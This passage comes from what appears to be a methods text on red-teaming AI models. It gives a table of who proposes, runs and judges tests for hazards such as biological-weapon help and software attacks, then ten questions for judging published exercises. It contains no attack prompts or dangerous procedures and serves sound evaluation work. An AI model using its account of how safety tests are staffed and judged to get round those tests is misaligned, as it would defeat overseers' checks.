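### Staffing by type of hazard

For biological weapons, most of the money should go to specialist testers, and the public should get a share only if a small pilot shows that some of its members probe the subject. AI testers can take over many of the repeated attacks for both biological and social harms.

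| Hazard | Who suggests what to look for | Who tests | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or stereotyped language | People from the groups affected | Anyone with good instructions, and AI testers | Two or more raters, mainly from the group affected |
| Unequal decisions about large numbers of people | People subject to the decisions, and lawyers | A program that submits paired applications | A statistician |
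| Faults in one language or culture | Local people, in workshops | Native speakers | Other native speakers |
| Medical advice | Clinicians, and patients with long-term conditions | Lay people using clinicians' scenarios | Two clinicians |
| Harm to people in distress | Clinicians and survivors | Paid adults, in long conversations with support available | Two or more clinicians with an itemised form |
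| Attacks on software | Security specialists | AI testers and skilled attackers | A program for whether the attack works, specialists for its severity |
| Help with a biological weapon | Biologists, public health officers and people who know past weapons programmes | Biologists paired with language-model experts | Specialists who have recently done the procedure |
| Help that a novice could use | Specialists, who choose a harmless substitute task | Novices, with and without the model | Specialists who do not know which novices had the model |
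| Biological accidents and unlisted dangers | Farmers, nurses, couriers and technicians, through a private form | Specialists | Vets, doctors or microbiologists |

### Questions for judging a published exercise

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* asks how organisers should document, report and manage the risks they find, and Feffer, Sinha and colleagues offer a bank of questions about the choices behind an exercise. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose which versions people tested and when, the subjects covered, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. A reader who wants to know whether a search could have found a severe hazard needs somewhat more:

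1. How many testers knew each subject, and how did the organiser check what they knew?
2. Who wrote the instructions, and could testers report a harm that the instructions left out?
3. How many people actually tried the hazard in question? If nobody did, the absence of findings means nothing.
4. Which version did they test, for how long, and how did it differ from the one the public received?
5. Did the organisers count refusals as evidence that the model lacked a capability?
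6. Who judged the answers, how often did the judges agree, and did anyone check their verdicts against cases with known answers?
7. What share of the transcripts did a specialist read, and what share of dangerous ones did any filter lose?
8. If the exercise claims to measure help to novices, did novices take part, and was there a comparison group without the model?
9. Who paid the testers, and who decided what to publish?
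10. What did the developer change, and did anyone repeat the successful attacks afterwards?
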